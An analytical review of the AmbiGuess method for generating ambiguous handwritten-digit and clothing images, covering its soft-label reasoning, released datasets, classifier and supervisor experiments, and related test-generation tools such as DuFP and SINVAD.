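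Weiss and colleagues justify the labels by arguing that D(z, c) approximates p(z | c), the density of class c at the code z, and that p(z | c) equals p(c | z) when both classes are equally common. The second claim is mistaken. The two are only proportional, because Bayes' rule divides the density of one class by the sum of both to get p(c | z). Halfway between the two example clusters, for instance, each class has a density of about 0.0018 but a probability of 0.5. The mistake doesn't affect the labels, because AmbiGuess also divides each output by the sum of both.

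The claim that the discriminator approximates a density is harder to defend. Let q(z | c) be the distribution of the codes that the encoder actually produces for class c. According to a standard result about adversarial training, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(z, c) = p(z | c) / [p(z | c) + q(z | c)].

If the encoder reaches its targets exactly, q equals p and the discriminator outputs one half for both classes. This happens at every code, because a normal distribution has some density everywhere. Even a code in the middle of the 3s would be labelled 0.5 for 3 and 0.5 for 8. Such a discriminator would pass the check on telling codes apart but fail the check on favouring the right class. The labels can be useful only if the discriminator falls short of this optimum.

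In practice it probably does, because it learns from a limited number of samples. Early in training, the encoder places some 8s on the left, and the discriminator learns to give a low output to a left-hand code with class 8. Later, this combination is very rare among both encoded and drawn codes, so the loss has little influence on the output there, which may well stay low. In the gap, both kinds of code are rare for both classes, so the outputs depend on how the network happens to interpolate between the areas where it had data, and nothing forces them to be equal on the centre line.

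The argument about densities would work if the encoder spread the codes of both classes evenly over the whole rectangle. In that case, q would be 1/60 everywhere. The target densities in the gap are much smaller than that, so D(z, c) would be roughly 60 times p(z | c), and dividing by the sum would give nearly the probability from Bayes' rule. But the third training step is meant to move the codes away from such an arrangement.

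When the encoder has only partly reached its targets, the labels can even favor the wrong class. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both targets have a density of 0.002 at some point in the gap, while the encoder's density there is 0.006 for 3s and 0.002 for 8s. The best discriminator would output 0.25 for class 3 and 0.5 for class 8, because the surplus of 3s makes a class 3 code at this point more likely to have come from the encoder. The soft label would then give 3 a probability of only one third, although three quarters of the real digits with codes near this point are 3s.

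An evenly split label therefore shows only that the discriminator's two outputs were about equal at that code, not that 3 and 8 are equally likely. Weiss and colleagues check the discriminator's accuracy on ordinary images but not its calibration. If the labels were calibrated, people would read images with a label of 0.6 for 8 as an 8 about 60% of the time. An implementer could calculate the label from the target distributions instead of using the discriminator. These labels would have a known meaning, but they would still describe the code and not the decoded image.

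The filter also resembles one of the supervisors that Weiss and colleagues later test. That supervisor scores an image by the difference between its two highest softmax probabilities, and AmbiGuess filters by the same difference, calculated from the discriminator's outputs. The circularity is much weaker than in Ambiguous-MNIST, though, because the discriminator works on latent codes and no image classifier takes part. A digit that every ordinary classifier confidently labels as a 3 can therefore get into the set.

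### Where the real unclear digits go

Emptying the gap also affects the few MNIST digits that really are unclear. The third training step penalises codes between the clusters, so it pushes an unclear digit labelled 3 towards the 3s and a nearly identical one labelled 8 towards the 8s. The encoder receives only the image, not the label, so it can separate the two digits only by switching abruptly from one cluster to the other in response to a small difference between the images.

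The decoder therefore learns from real unclear digits mostly at codes inside the clusters, and gets hardly any examples at the codes that AmbiGuess samples. This affects few images, because MNIST has so few unclear digits. But those digits are the only direct evidence of what people's ambiguous handwriting looks like, and the arrangement of the latent space makes little use of them.

One could test the method on the 18 potentially ambiguous digits that Weiss and colleagues picked out of the MNIST test set, by encoding each digit with the autoencoders for its two plausible classes and counting how many codes fall in the gap. If most of the codes fall inside a cluster, a code's position is a poor guide to whether its image is ambiguous.

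### The released datasets

Weiss and colleagues used AmbiGuess to make one set of digits from MNIST and one set of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They trained 20 rAAEs for each of the 45 pairs of classes, or 900 per dataset before the acceptance checks, because training turns out differently each time and they wanted the variety. They probably needed it, since these autoencoders encode each image as only two numbers, compared with 32 in the VAE behind Ambiguous-MNIST. Requiring an even label also confines the points to part of the rectangle. If that part is a narrow vertical strip, as the formula for P(8 | z) would imply, only the height of the point can vary much, and a single autoencoder can produce little more than one gradually changing series of images.

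| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Number per dataset in the paper | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Largest difference between the two class probabilities | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Range of each class probability | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Number in the public MNIST download | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Number in the public Fashion-MNIST download | about 9,100 | about 9,100 |

The threshold is lower for test images because Weiss and colleagues wanted those images to be clearly ambiguous. They wanted the training images to connect more smoothly with ordinary ones, but the connection is only partial. An ordinary image has a label of 1 for its class, and no ambiguous training image has a class probability above 0.7, so a classifier gets no examples of slightly unclear digits with labels such as 0.9 and 0.1.

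The training images familiarize the classifier with ambiguous images, so that ambiguous test images are not also OOD. In *Mnist-Ambiguous*, the description that accompanies the download, Weiss, Gómez and Tonella therefore recommend training on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images for research on aleatoric uncertainty.

As of October 2024, the loading script in *mnist_ambiguous*, by Weiss, Gómez and Tonella, fetched the same file of test images for both the training set and the test set. Anyone who uses this script to load the recommended mixture trains a classifier on the same images that will later test it. The classifier could then give the right soft labels from memory, so its results would be weak evidence of how it handles new ambiguous digits. In May 2025, the file list of *mnist_ambiguous*, by mweiss (Weiss's account name), showed that the script had not changed for about two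 years.

The Fashion-MNIST download, *fashion_mnist_ambiguous* by mweiss, also has training and test sets of equal size. The equal sizes are consistent with the same error but don't prove it. The paper's experiments may not have used either download. *Replication package for the EMSE paper "Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity"* (2023) archives the code and datasets, so a researcher can check there whether the training and test images are the same.

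### The number of pairs

A problem with n classes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. The number of pairs grows quadratically, not exponentially as Weiss and colleagues write, so ten times as many classes make roughly a hundred times as many pairs. At 20 autoencoders per pair, a thousand classes would require training almost ten million autoencoders.

Weiss and colleagues reply that most pairs don't need an autoencoder, because only some classes are easy to confuse. In their example of a self-driving car that classifies other vehicles, a vehicle might be either a pick-up or an SUV, but it is hard to imagine one that could be either an SUV or a bicycle. This is a good answer where people who know the subject can list the confusable pairs. Choosing the pairs that an existing classifier confuses most often, as someone with a thousand classes might, would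 make the test set depend on a classifier again. It would also leave out pairs that people find difficult but the classifier separates with confidence.

They did not follow this advice for Fashion-MNIST, where they trained autoencoders for all 45 pairs of classes. The classes include four kinds of upper-body clothing (T-shirt, pullover, coat and shirt) and three kinds of footwear (sandal, sneaker and ankle boot). The nine pairs within these two groups are the most obvious candidates for realistic ambiguity, unlike most of the other pairs, such as trousers and bags.

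### What the authors saw in their images

Weiss and colleagues reviewed 300 random test images from each dataset by eye. Many of the digits combine features of both classes where the shapes allow it. One can pass for a 3 or an 8, and another for a 2 or an 8. In a blend of 0 and 7, only the upper bar of the 7 merges with the 0, and both digits remain clearly visible.

They judged only a few of the digits to be bad, meaning clearly unambiguous or invalid, but don't say how many. A count would have been useful, since even ten bad digits out of 300 could mean a rate anywhere from 2% to 6% in the whole set. They also judged the digits themselves, and it is easier to find two digits in an image if you know which two to look for. They leave a comprehensive study with human readers to future work.

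Weiss and colleagues' example of a bad digit is an image that most people would read as a plain 0, although its label also gives a high probability to 1. A barely visible slanted line runs through the 0, and they suggest that this line was enough to cause the discriminator's mistake. However, the discriminator's input is the code, so the faintness of the line in the decoded image has no direct effect on the label. More likely, the code got a fairly even label because of its position in the latent space, and the decoder then turned it into a 0 with hardly any trace of a 1.

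Encoding the generated images again and discarding those whose new code is far from the original could catch such images. But this check might also remove good blends, because the encoder was trained to keep codes out of the gap.

The clothing images are less convincing. Weiss and colleagues consider realistic ambiguity impossible between most Fashion-MNIST classes, so they asked only whether people would hesitate over an image, even if no such object could exist. Most of the images are overlays of two items that merge only where their shapes coincide. Sometimes the features the items don't share fade. In a blend of a shoe and a bag, the tip of the shoe and the lower corners of the bag are barely noticeable, and what remains resembles both. In other overlays one item dominates, and most people would see only that item, such as an ordinary ankle boot.

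Weiss, Gómez and Tonella warn that the images in their ambiguous Fashion-MNIST set do not resemble real-world photographs, but they still count the true label as ambiguous. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of true ambiguity, which depends on the distribution that produces the data. A supervisor that rejects such an overlay as out-of-distribution is arguably right.

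## What AmbiGuess images show about classifiers and supervisors

Weiss and colleagues ran two experiments on their AmbiGuess images. They first tested whether classifiers divide their probability between the two intended classes, and then whether 16 supervisors give the images worse scores than ordinary images. Most of the classifiers had already been trained on other AmbiGuess images, which affects nearly every result.

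### Three ways to count a correct answer

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure for ambiguous images, because a classifier that outputs the less likely of two plausible classes has hardly made a mistake. Weiss and colleagues therefore use three measures:

- **Top-1 accuracy** is the share of images for which the classifier's most probable class is the correct one. For an ambiguous image, the correct class is the one with the higher probability in the soft label.
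- **Top-2 accuracy** is the share for which the correct class is among the classifier's two most probable classes.
- **Top-pair accuracy**, which they introduced, is the share for which the classifier's two most probable classes are the two in the soft label, in either order.

An image might be labelled 0.47 for 3 and 0.53 for 8. A classifier that gives 0.50 to 3, 0.40 to 8 and 0.10 to 5 fails on top-1 accuracy, because 8 is the correct class, but passes on top-2 and top-pair accuracy. Another classifier that gives 0.60 to 8, 0.30 to 5 and 0.10 to 3 passes on top-1 and top-2 but fails on top-pair, because it ranks 5 above 3. The second classifier is better by ordinary top-1 accuracy, although only the first ranks both intended digits highest. A classifier that picked two of the ten digits at random would have a top-pair accuracy of 1 in 45, or about 2%.

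### Training with and without ambiguous images

Weiss and colleagues used four network designs: a small convolutional network, a fully connected network, and two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet. They trained each design once on ordinary images only (clean training) and once on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images (mixed training). For comparison, they did the same with Ambiguous-MNIST, using its own training images in the mixture. The results below are averages over the four designs.

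| Ambiguous test set | Training | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess, MNIST | mixed | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| AmbiGuess, MNIST | clean | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| AmbiGuess, Fashion-MNIST | mixed | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| AmbiGuess, Fashion-MNIST | clean | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | mixed | 0.72 | 0.91 | – | 0.88 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | clean | 0.65 | 0.85 | – | 0.68 |

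There is no top-pair accuracy figure for Ambiguous-MNIST because many of its images are labeled with only one class. On ordinary test images, mean entropy was between 0.10 and 0.15 for digits and about 0.34 for clothing.

After mixed training, the two most probable classes were the intended ones for 95% of the blended digits. Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly on MNIST, from 97.42% to 96.98%, or about a sixth more errors, and barely changed on Fashion-MNIST. The fully connected network seems to account for most of the drop on MNIST, since the accuracy of the other three designs still rounded to 99%.

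After clean training, top-pair accuracy on the digits was only 0.32, so for about two thirds of the images at least one other digit was in the classifier's top two. Much of the difficulty for an ordinary classifier therefore seems to be that the images are unlike its training data. If they differed from ordinary images only in showing two digits at once, a classifier that recognises both digits should usually rank those two highest.

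DenseNet is the clearest case. After clean training, it classified about 99% of ordinary digits correctly, but its top-pair accuracy on the blends was 0.20, and for 47% of them the correct class was not in its top two. Its mean entropy on the blends was only 0.31, lower than that of a 0.9 to 0.1 split, so it was fairly confident about most of them.

Some failures may also occur because a blend looks like a third digit. If a clean-trained classifier outputs 9 for a blend of 0 and 7, most people might also see a 9, but top-pair accuracy counts the output as a failure. A mixed-trained classifier can succeed on the same image by learning that AmbiGuess labels such shapes as 0 and 7. To tell bad predictions from bad labels, one would have to show people the images on which the clean-trained classifiers chose a third digit.

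The mixed result is also less impressive than it looks, because the same autoencoders produced the training and test images. The 20,000 training images came from at most 900 autoencoders, an average of at least 22 images each. Each autoencoder's latent space has only two dimensions, so a typical test image probably closely resembles some training images with the same pair of classes. The classifier may have learned to recognise these groups of similar images.

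Holding out half of the autoencoders for each pair would be a stricter test. Holding out a whole pair, such as 3 and 8, would be stricter still, because the classifier would never train on blends of those two digits. If it then gave similar probabilities to both digits for such a blend, it would have learned something about ambiguity that carries over to new pairs.

The top-1 figures add to the doubt about whether the discriminator's labels describe the decoded images. All four mixed-trained classifier designs had a top-1 accuracy of 0.53 or 0.54. When the correct digit was in the top two, they ranked it first in only 54% of cases (0.53 divided by 0.98), barely above chance. Weiss and colleagues expected chance to play a large part, since the labels are nearly even. But a label can give one digit as much as 0.625 and the other 0.375, and if that difference were visible in the image, a classifier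 trained on similar images should detect it more often.

### Is AmbiGuess more ambiguous than Ambiguous-MNIST?

Weiss and colleagues conclude from the mixed-training rows that their digits are more ambiguous than those of Ambiguous-MNIST, because classifiers have lower top-1 accuracy, higher top-2 accuracy and higher entropy on them. The top-1 difference mostly reflects the 37% of Ambiguous-MNIST images with unambiguous labels. A classifier that got all of these right and half of the others would score 0.685, close to the observed 0.72. The comparison therefore supports the claim that AmbiGuess contains fewer clear digits, but not the claim that its unclear digits are better blends.

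The top-2 difference may come partly from the labels. Ambiguous-MNIST draws each label at random from an ensemble's probabilities for all ten digits, so some samples have a third-choice digit as their label, which a classifier can't predict. An AmbiGuess label gives no probability to a third digit.

The entropy difference nearly disappeared when the networks were trained only on clean data, without either ambiguous set. Average entropy was then 0.73 on AmbiGuess and 0.68 on Ambiguous-MNIST. Only the small convolutional network was clearly more uncertain about AmbiGuess, with an entropy of 1.07 against 0.81. For the other three designs, the difference was 0.06 or less, and two of them had slightly higher entropy on Ambiguous-MNIST.

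Mixed training also raised top-2 accuracy on Ambiguous-MNIST only from 0.85 to 0.91, compared with 0.64 to 0.98 on AmbiGuess. Ambiguous-MNIST seems to be much less out-of-distribution for an ordinary classifier, as expected, because its generation process discarded images on which networks trained on ordinary MNIST disagreed.

### A mean entropy above the two-way maximum

The mean entropy on the AmbiGuess digits was 1.22. This is above the maximum for a prediction split between only two digits, whether entropy is measured in nats (0.693) or bits (1), so some of the classifiers must have assigned probability to other digits as well.

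Weiss and colleagues don't state the unit. Uncertainty Wizard is a software library for such scores, and its documentation, *uncertainty_wizard.quantifiers package*, specifies base 2 for the entropy of averaged predictions, which would give bits. The results for the separate designs also point to bits.

| Design, after mixed training | Top-pair, AmbiGuess digits | Mean entropy, AmbiGuess digits | Mean entropy, Ambiguous-MNIST |
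|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.98 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| Fully connected network | 0.86 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

The soft labels in the AmbiGuess test set range from an even split to 0.625 and 0.375, so their entropies lie between 0.95 and 1 bit. The entropies of DenseNet's and ResNet-50's predictions match this range almost exactly if they are measured in bits. If they are in nats, both networks regularly gave about a tenth of their probability to a third digit, which is possible but would make the match a coincidence.

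If the unit is bits, only the two simpler networks exceed the maximum of 1 bit, and they raise the average to 1.22. They may have done so while giving little probability to other digits. For example, a classifier that gives 0.465 to each intended digit and spreads the remaining 0.07 evenly over the other eight has an entropy of 1.51 bits. An even split between three digits has 1.58 bits, so a classifier that wrongly treats a two-way blend as a three-way one gets a higher entropy than one that describes it perfectly. Above 1 bit, a higher mean entropy is therefore not evidence of better two-way ambiguity.

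For DenseNet and ResNet-50, which stay within the limit, AmbiGuess still has higher entropy than Ambiguous-MNIST. The clear digits in Ambiguous-MNIST could also explain this. If the 37% of its images with unambiguous labels had zero entropy and the rest had 1 bit, the mean would be 0.63 bits, close to the 0.67 both networks produced.

### How the supervisors work

The second experiment compares 16 supervisors, four of which score an image from a single softmax output. Their scores are the highest probability, the difference between the two highest probabilities, softmax entropy, and DeepGini, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For an even two-way split, DeepGini is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and for a split of 0.99 to 0.01 it is about 0.02. When only two classes have any probability, all four scores depend only on the larger one and put images in the same order, so it isn't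 surprising that their results are nearly identical.

Monte-Carlo dropout keeps dropout on during prediction as well as training, so repeated runs of one network on the same image give slightly different outputs. A supervisor can treat the runs like the members of an ensemble and use the highest average probability, the predictive entropy or the mutual information. It can also use the variation ratio, which Uncertainty Wizard defines as 1 − w/S, where S is the number of runs and w the number that agree with the overall prediction. If 70 of 100 runs predict a 3 and the rest predict an 8, the variation ratio is 0.3.

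Weiss and colleagues also tested an ensemble of 20 networks, using the same scores as for dropout except the variation ratio. Another supervisor, Dissector, trains a small classifier on the output of each layer of the network and checks how strongly these classifiers support the final prediction.

Surprise adequacy ignores the softmax probabilities and looks at activations, the values that units inside the network take for an image. It compares them with the activations of training images, mainly those in the predicted class. There are three versions:

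- **LSA** (likelihood-based surprise adequacy) estimates how densely the training activations are packed around those of the new image. A low density gives a high surprise.
- **MDSA** (Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy) measures the distance from the class average, scaled by how much the class varies in each direction. If a is the new image's activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the class's training activations, the distance is √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)). In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean.
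- **DSA** (distance-based surprise adequacy) finds the nearest training image of the predicted class and divides the distance to it by the distance from there to the nearest training image of another class. It is slow, so Weiss and colleagues used only 30% of the training data.

The last supervisor is a VAE. If it is trained on ordinary digits, it should reconstruct a digit well and a shoe badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. This VAE plays no part in generating the ambiguous images.

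Weiss and colleagues left out DDU and some similar methods, because these do not give the single continuous score that an AUROC requires.

### What each supervisor detected

Every supervisor had to separate ordinary test images from four kinds of difficult ones. The ambiguous images came from AmbiGuess. The adversarial images were ordinary images that four standard attacks had changed slightly to make the network misclassify them. The corrupted images had damage, such as noise, that left their correct class unchanged. The invalid images were clothing for the digit classifiers and digits for the clothing classifiers. Weiss and colleagues used mixed training for all classifiers and trained each design five times.

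Each cell gives the AUROC on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST.

| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Dropout, entropy | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Dropout, variation ratio | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
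| Ensemble, entropy | 0.97 / 0.89 | – | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84 / 0.57 | – | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Dissector | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| DSA | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| LSA | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| MDSA | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
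| VAE reconstruction error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

Weiss and colleagues did not test ensembles on adversarial images, because the attacks target one particular network.

Softmax entropy was among the best supervisors on ambiguous images but weaker on the other three kinds. MDSA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.94 on adversarial digits and 0.31 on ambiguous ones. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the two groups of supervisors complement each other and that developers need several different supervisors to detect all four kinds of image.

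The division is imperfect. On MNIST, mutual information from dropout reached between 0.78 and 0.87 on all four kinds of image. In theory it should be poor at finding ambiguity, since mutual information is zero when the networks all predict the same even split. In practice, networks rarely predict exactly the same probabilities, and small differences matter most near an even split. If one network's raw score for the digit 3 is 0.5 higher than another's, its probability for 3 can be 0.62 rather than 0.5, but only 0.994 rather than 0.99. Ambiguous images can therefore have higher mutual information than clear ones even if the networks have learned equally well from both. Mixed training may also have left some epistemic uncertainty about the blends.

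The variation ratio has the reverse problem. If every run gives an image 0.52 for 3 and 0.48 for 8, every run predicts a 3, and the variation ratio is zero, as it would be for a clear digit. This may be why it did worse than the other dropout scores on ambiguous digits.

The results on adversarial images depend heavily on the attack. A weak attack stops as soon as the network's prediction changes, which leaves the image near the decision boundary with a fairly low top probability. A stronger attack can push the probability of the wrong class close to 1, and softmax scores would not flag that image. Weiss and colleagues think attacks on surprise adequacy or the VAE are also possible, though harder.

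A VAE trained on digits detected clothing as invalid almost perfectly, but one trained on clothing did no better than chance at detecting digits. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a VAE trained on detailed pictures of clothing also learns to rebuild simpler pictures such as digits. MDSA did well in both cases and is much faster than DSA, so they recommend it as a general detector of unfamiliar images.

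The appendix gives a separate table for each of the four designs, but all four contain the same mean AUROCs as the overall table and differ only in the standard deviations. The designs differed widely in entropy in the first experiment, so it isn't plausible that their means would match to two decimal places in all 122 cells. The overall means were probably copied into all four tables by mistake, so readers can't use these tables to check whether the pattern holds for each design. The missing values may be in *Replication package for the EMSE paper "Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity"*.

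### When ambiguous images look too familiar

LSA's AUROC on ambiguous digits is 0.17, far below chance. In 83% of random pairs of one ordinary and one ambiguous digit, LSA gives the ordinary digit the higher surprise score.

According to Weiss and colleagues, the low values confirm that surprise adequacy detects only OOD images, because mixed training makes the ambiguous images in-distribution. This would explain values near 0.5, but not values near zero. A likely reason for the values near zero is that the generated images vary less than handwriting. Each autoencoder produces smooth images that are similar to one another, and many of them were in the training set, so a new ambiguous image may have activations very close to those of many training images. An ordinary test digit, written by a person with their own handwriting, may have no such close neighbours.

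Reversing the score, so that unusually familiar images count as ambiguous, would turn 0.17 into 0.83. But if the explanation above is right, the reversed score would mostly detect whether an autoencoder generated the image, not whether the image is ambiguous. Passing clear digits through the same autoencoders without blending them would test this, as with Ambiguous-MNIST.

The same doubt applies to softmax entropy's score of 0.97, since a mixed-trained classifier could learn to split its prediction evenly whenever it detects the smooth look of an autoencoder's output. The 18 potentially ambiguous digits in the real MNIST test set would provide a small but useful check. If the mixed-trained classifier's entropy on these digits were no higher than a clean-trained classifier's, it would have learned to recognize AmbiGuess images rather than unclear handwriting.

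### How much depends on mixed training

Weiss and colleagues chose mixed training so that the blends would be ambiguous without also being out-of-distribution (OOD). This was a good reason, because if the classifiers were trained only on clean images, an OOD detector could flag a blend for being unfamiliar, and that would count as detecting ambiguity.

However, of the four kinds of difficult image, the training set included only the ambiguous ones. This made ambiguous images in-distribution and the other three kinds OOD, so the design almost guaranteed that detectors of unfamiliar images would fail on the ambiguous set. If the training set had also contained corrupted images, the surprise scores would presumably have become worse at detecting those too. The experiment is much more informative about the softmax scores, which could have failed on ambiguous images even after mixed training.

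The supervisors thus complement each other, with some detecting familiar images that have two plausible classes and others detecting unfamiliar images of any kind. An ordinary classifier, however, has trained on hardly any ambiguous images, so MDSA might well flag AmbiGuess blends because they are unfamiliar rather than because they are ambiguous. Softmax entropy would probably fall below the AUROC of 0.97 it reached with mixed training, since DenseNet classified the blends confidently after clean training. It would still have some value, because even DenseNet had a mean entropy of 0.31 on the blends and 0.03 on ordinary digits. Weiss and colleagues report AUROCs only for mixed-trained classifiers, so the size of the drop is unknown.

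Mixed training also weakens their side conclusion that ambiguous images lie close to a classifier's decision boundary. They take the good results of softmax scores as a sign of this. That is plausible for the classifiers with mixed training, but those classifiers had trained on thousands of nearly evenly split blends, which would tend to pull the boundary towards such images. The classifiers trained only on clean images give the idea much less support, because their top two classes were usually not the intended pair.

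The main drawback of using several supervisors is more false alarms. If softmax entropy and MDSA each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images, a system that rejects any image flagged by either one will reject between 5% and 10% of them. Weiss and colleagues also point out that the supervisors that worked well on ambiguous images all rely on softmax probabilities, so they can't be used on a network that outputs a continuous number such as a steering angle.

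### Ambiguity and atypicality in test prioritization

Weiss and colleagues also suggest using ambiguous images to evaluate test prioritization, which orders unlabelled test images so that people label the likely mistakes first. Ambiguous images should come early, because the classifier is likely to get them wrong. In active learning they should come late, because more training can't remove the ambiguity.

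*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes DuFP, a prioritization method similar to combining supervisors. DuFP uses the network's features to give each input two scores. The ambiguity score compares the predicted class with its strongest rival, and the atypicality score measures how little support the prediction has in the training data. For each class c, DuFP finds the distance r from the input to its k-th nearest training example of that class, where k is a fixed share of the class. It then estimates the class's density at the input as proportional to 1/r^d, where d is the number of feature dimensions.

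Suppose there are two features and the classes are equally common. One image has distances of 1 to the 3s and 1.1 to the 8s. Its density for 8 is 0.83 times its density for 3, so the two classes are similarly likely, and both densities are high. Another image has distances of 5 and 10. Its density for 3 is four times its density for 8, so 3 is clearly more likely, but that density is only a twenty-fifth of the first image's density for 3. The ambiguity score flags the first image, and the atypicality score flags the second.

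Li and colleagues use two crescent-shaped clusters of points to illustrate why both scores are needed. The ambiguity score was high near the decision boundary but low far from it, even where there were no training data. The atypicality score was high far from the data but too low near the boundary. They then compared DuFP with 23 other methods on image and text data, measuring how early each method placed misclassified inputs in its order. DuFP ranked first in 14 of 18 cases and second in the other four.

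This supports the general claim that the two kinds of score find different mistakes, and here the classifier was not trained on generated blends. It does not replicate the result on true ambiguity, because the ambiguity score describes where an input lies among a particular network's features. A clear 8 that the network places among the 3s and 8s would count as ambiguous. The inputs were also ordinary, corrupted or adversarial, and the aim was to find misclassified ones, whatever the cause. Li and colleagues have released their code, so one could run DuFP on AmbiGuess images with clean-trained and mixed-trained classifiers. If the explanation for LSA's low values is right, the blends should have high atypicality scores with clean training and low ones with mixed training, even though people would read the images the same way.

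## Searching for the decision boundary of a given classifier

AmbiGuess generates its images without using the classifier under test. Several other tools run that classifier at every step and use its outputs to search latent space for its decision boundary. They are good at finding images that the classifier misclassifies or nearly misclassifies, but misclassifying an image that people can read in two ways is hardly a fault.

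### SINVAD

If a program changes the pixels of a digit freely until a classifier's answer changes, the result often looks like static. SINVAD, the tool that Kang and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this by changing the image's latent code and decoding the result with a VAE. The code of an MNIST digit has 400 numbers, compared with two in AmbiGuess. The simplest version of the search is hill climbing:

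1. Start from a code, and decode it.
2. Add a random number, drawn from a standard normal distribution, to one entry of the code.
3. Decode the new code and calculate a fitness score for the image.
4. Keep the change if the score improves. Otherwise undo it, and go on to the next entry.

The tester chooses the score to suit the aim. To find images near the boundary, Kang and colleagues start from a test image i₀ and minimise

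f(i) = ∞ if the classifier gives i and i₀ the same class, and |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise,

where E is the VAE's encoder. The search therefore rejects every image that leaves the prediction unchanged, and among the rest it prefers the one whose code is closest to the original. Such an image tends to lie just across the boundary. For this score they use a genetic algorithm instead of hill climbing. It keeps a population of codes, combines parts of them, adds a little noise and selects the codes with the lowest scores.

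The score doesn't depend on how people would read the image. A search that starts from a clear 4 may therefore end with a cross between a 4 and a 9, a digit that is still clearly a 4, or one that is now clearly a 9.

In the first of four experiments, Kang and colleagues compared the search on codes with a search on raw pixels, giving both the same target for LSA, the density-based surprise score. Both searches came about equally close to the target, but the pixel search produced a pattern without global structure, while the search on codes produced something like a digit. They compared examples by eye, so the experiment does not measure how often either search produces plausible images.

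They then generated 10,000 images with the boundary score and tested whether these lie near the boundary. They ran the classifier repeatedly with dropout on, took the standard deviation of each class's predicted probability over the runs, and summed these across classes to measure how much the predictions varied. The sum was 0.7456 for the generated digits and 0.1365 for ordinary test digits. On the other dataset, it was 0.7853 for generated images and 0.0202 for test images. That dataset appears as CIFAR-10 in the results table, but the experimental setup includes only MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), so the label is probably a mistake.

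This is good evidence that the images lie near the boundary, but only weak evidence that they are ambiguous. Like mutual information, the sum of standard deviations is zero when every run splits its probability evenly between two digits, and it rises only when the runs disagree. A value of 0.7456 shared between two classes means a standard deviation of about 0.37 for each, so the runs must often have predicted different digits fairly confidently, which suggests epistemic uncertainty.

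The third experiment looked for house numbers on which two networks disagree, a nine-layer network N and the larger VGG-19 as N′. Let c be the class that N′ gives the original image. The search accepts only images to which N gives a class other than c, and multiplies the distance from the original by

m = 2 + N(i)[c] − N′(i)[c],

where N(i)[c] is the probability that N gives to c. The factor is lowest, at 1, when N rules out c and N′ is certain of it. As printed, however, the rule doesn't require N′ to keep its answer, so the search could return an image on which both networks have changed their minds. Kang and colleagues show only a few examples and call the results far from conclusive. They suggest that if many of the images had grey backgrounds, for instance, a tester might infer that one network has trouble with grey backgrounds.

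In the last experiment, they counted how often the search can turn a digit of one class into an image that the classifier assigns to a chosen other class. With 1,000 attempts per pair of digits, the success rate separated easily confused pairs from distinct ones more sharply than the classifier's test errors did. They then mixed up some of the training labels of 0s and 1s and trained a network at each level of mixing. The search's success rate rose steadily with the mixing, while the test error rose noticeably only once a large share of the labels was wrong. This is plausible, since a network trained on 0s with 10% wrong labels should still give a clear 0 a probability of about 0.9 of being a 0 and classify it correctly.

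*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) added the evidence about human readers that the first paper lacked. More than 500 people made 18,000 evaluations of 800 images, about 22 per image, and said whether each image looked like a given pair of classes. Participants found SINVAD's images more confusing than those of other generators and took longer to evaluate them. So a search that uses a classifier can produce images that are ambiguous to people as well. But the study compared generators, so a tester still doesn't know whether a particular SINVAD image is ambiguous.

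### Manifold-based test generation

*Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a conditional VAE to generate test images that come with a correct label, so that nobody has to label them by hand. The encoder and decoder of a conditional VAE receive the class as an extra input. When the class is 4, the decoder generates an image of a 4, and the latent code determines what sort of 4 it is.

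They also trained two such VAEs, one on top of the other. A VAE's codes z match the standard normal distribution only imperfectly, so a random draw from it may land where the decoder has had little practice. The upper VAE learns to encode the codes z themselves as new codes u, which follow the normal distribution more closely. The program then generates tests in a loop:

1. Choose a class ŷ at random.
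2. Draw a code u of 32 numbers from a standard normal distribution.
3. Decode u into a code z and then z into an image, giving both decoders the class ŷ.
4. Run the classifier on the image. If its prediction differs from ŷ, count the image as "fault-revealing".
5. Discard the image if its code is very close to that of an earlier one with the same class.

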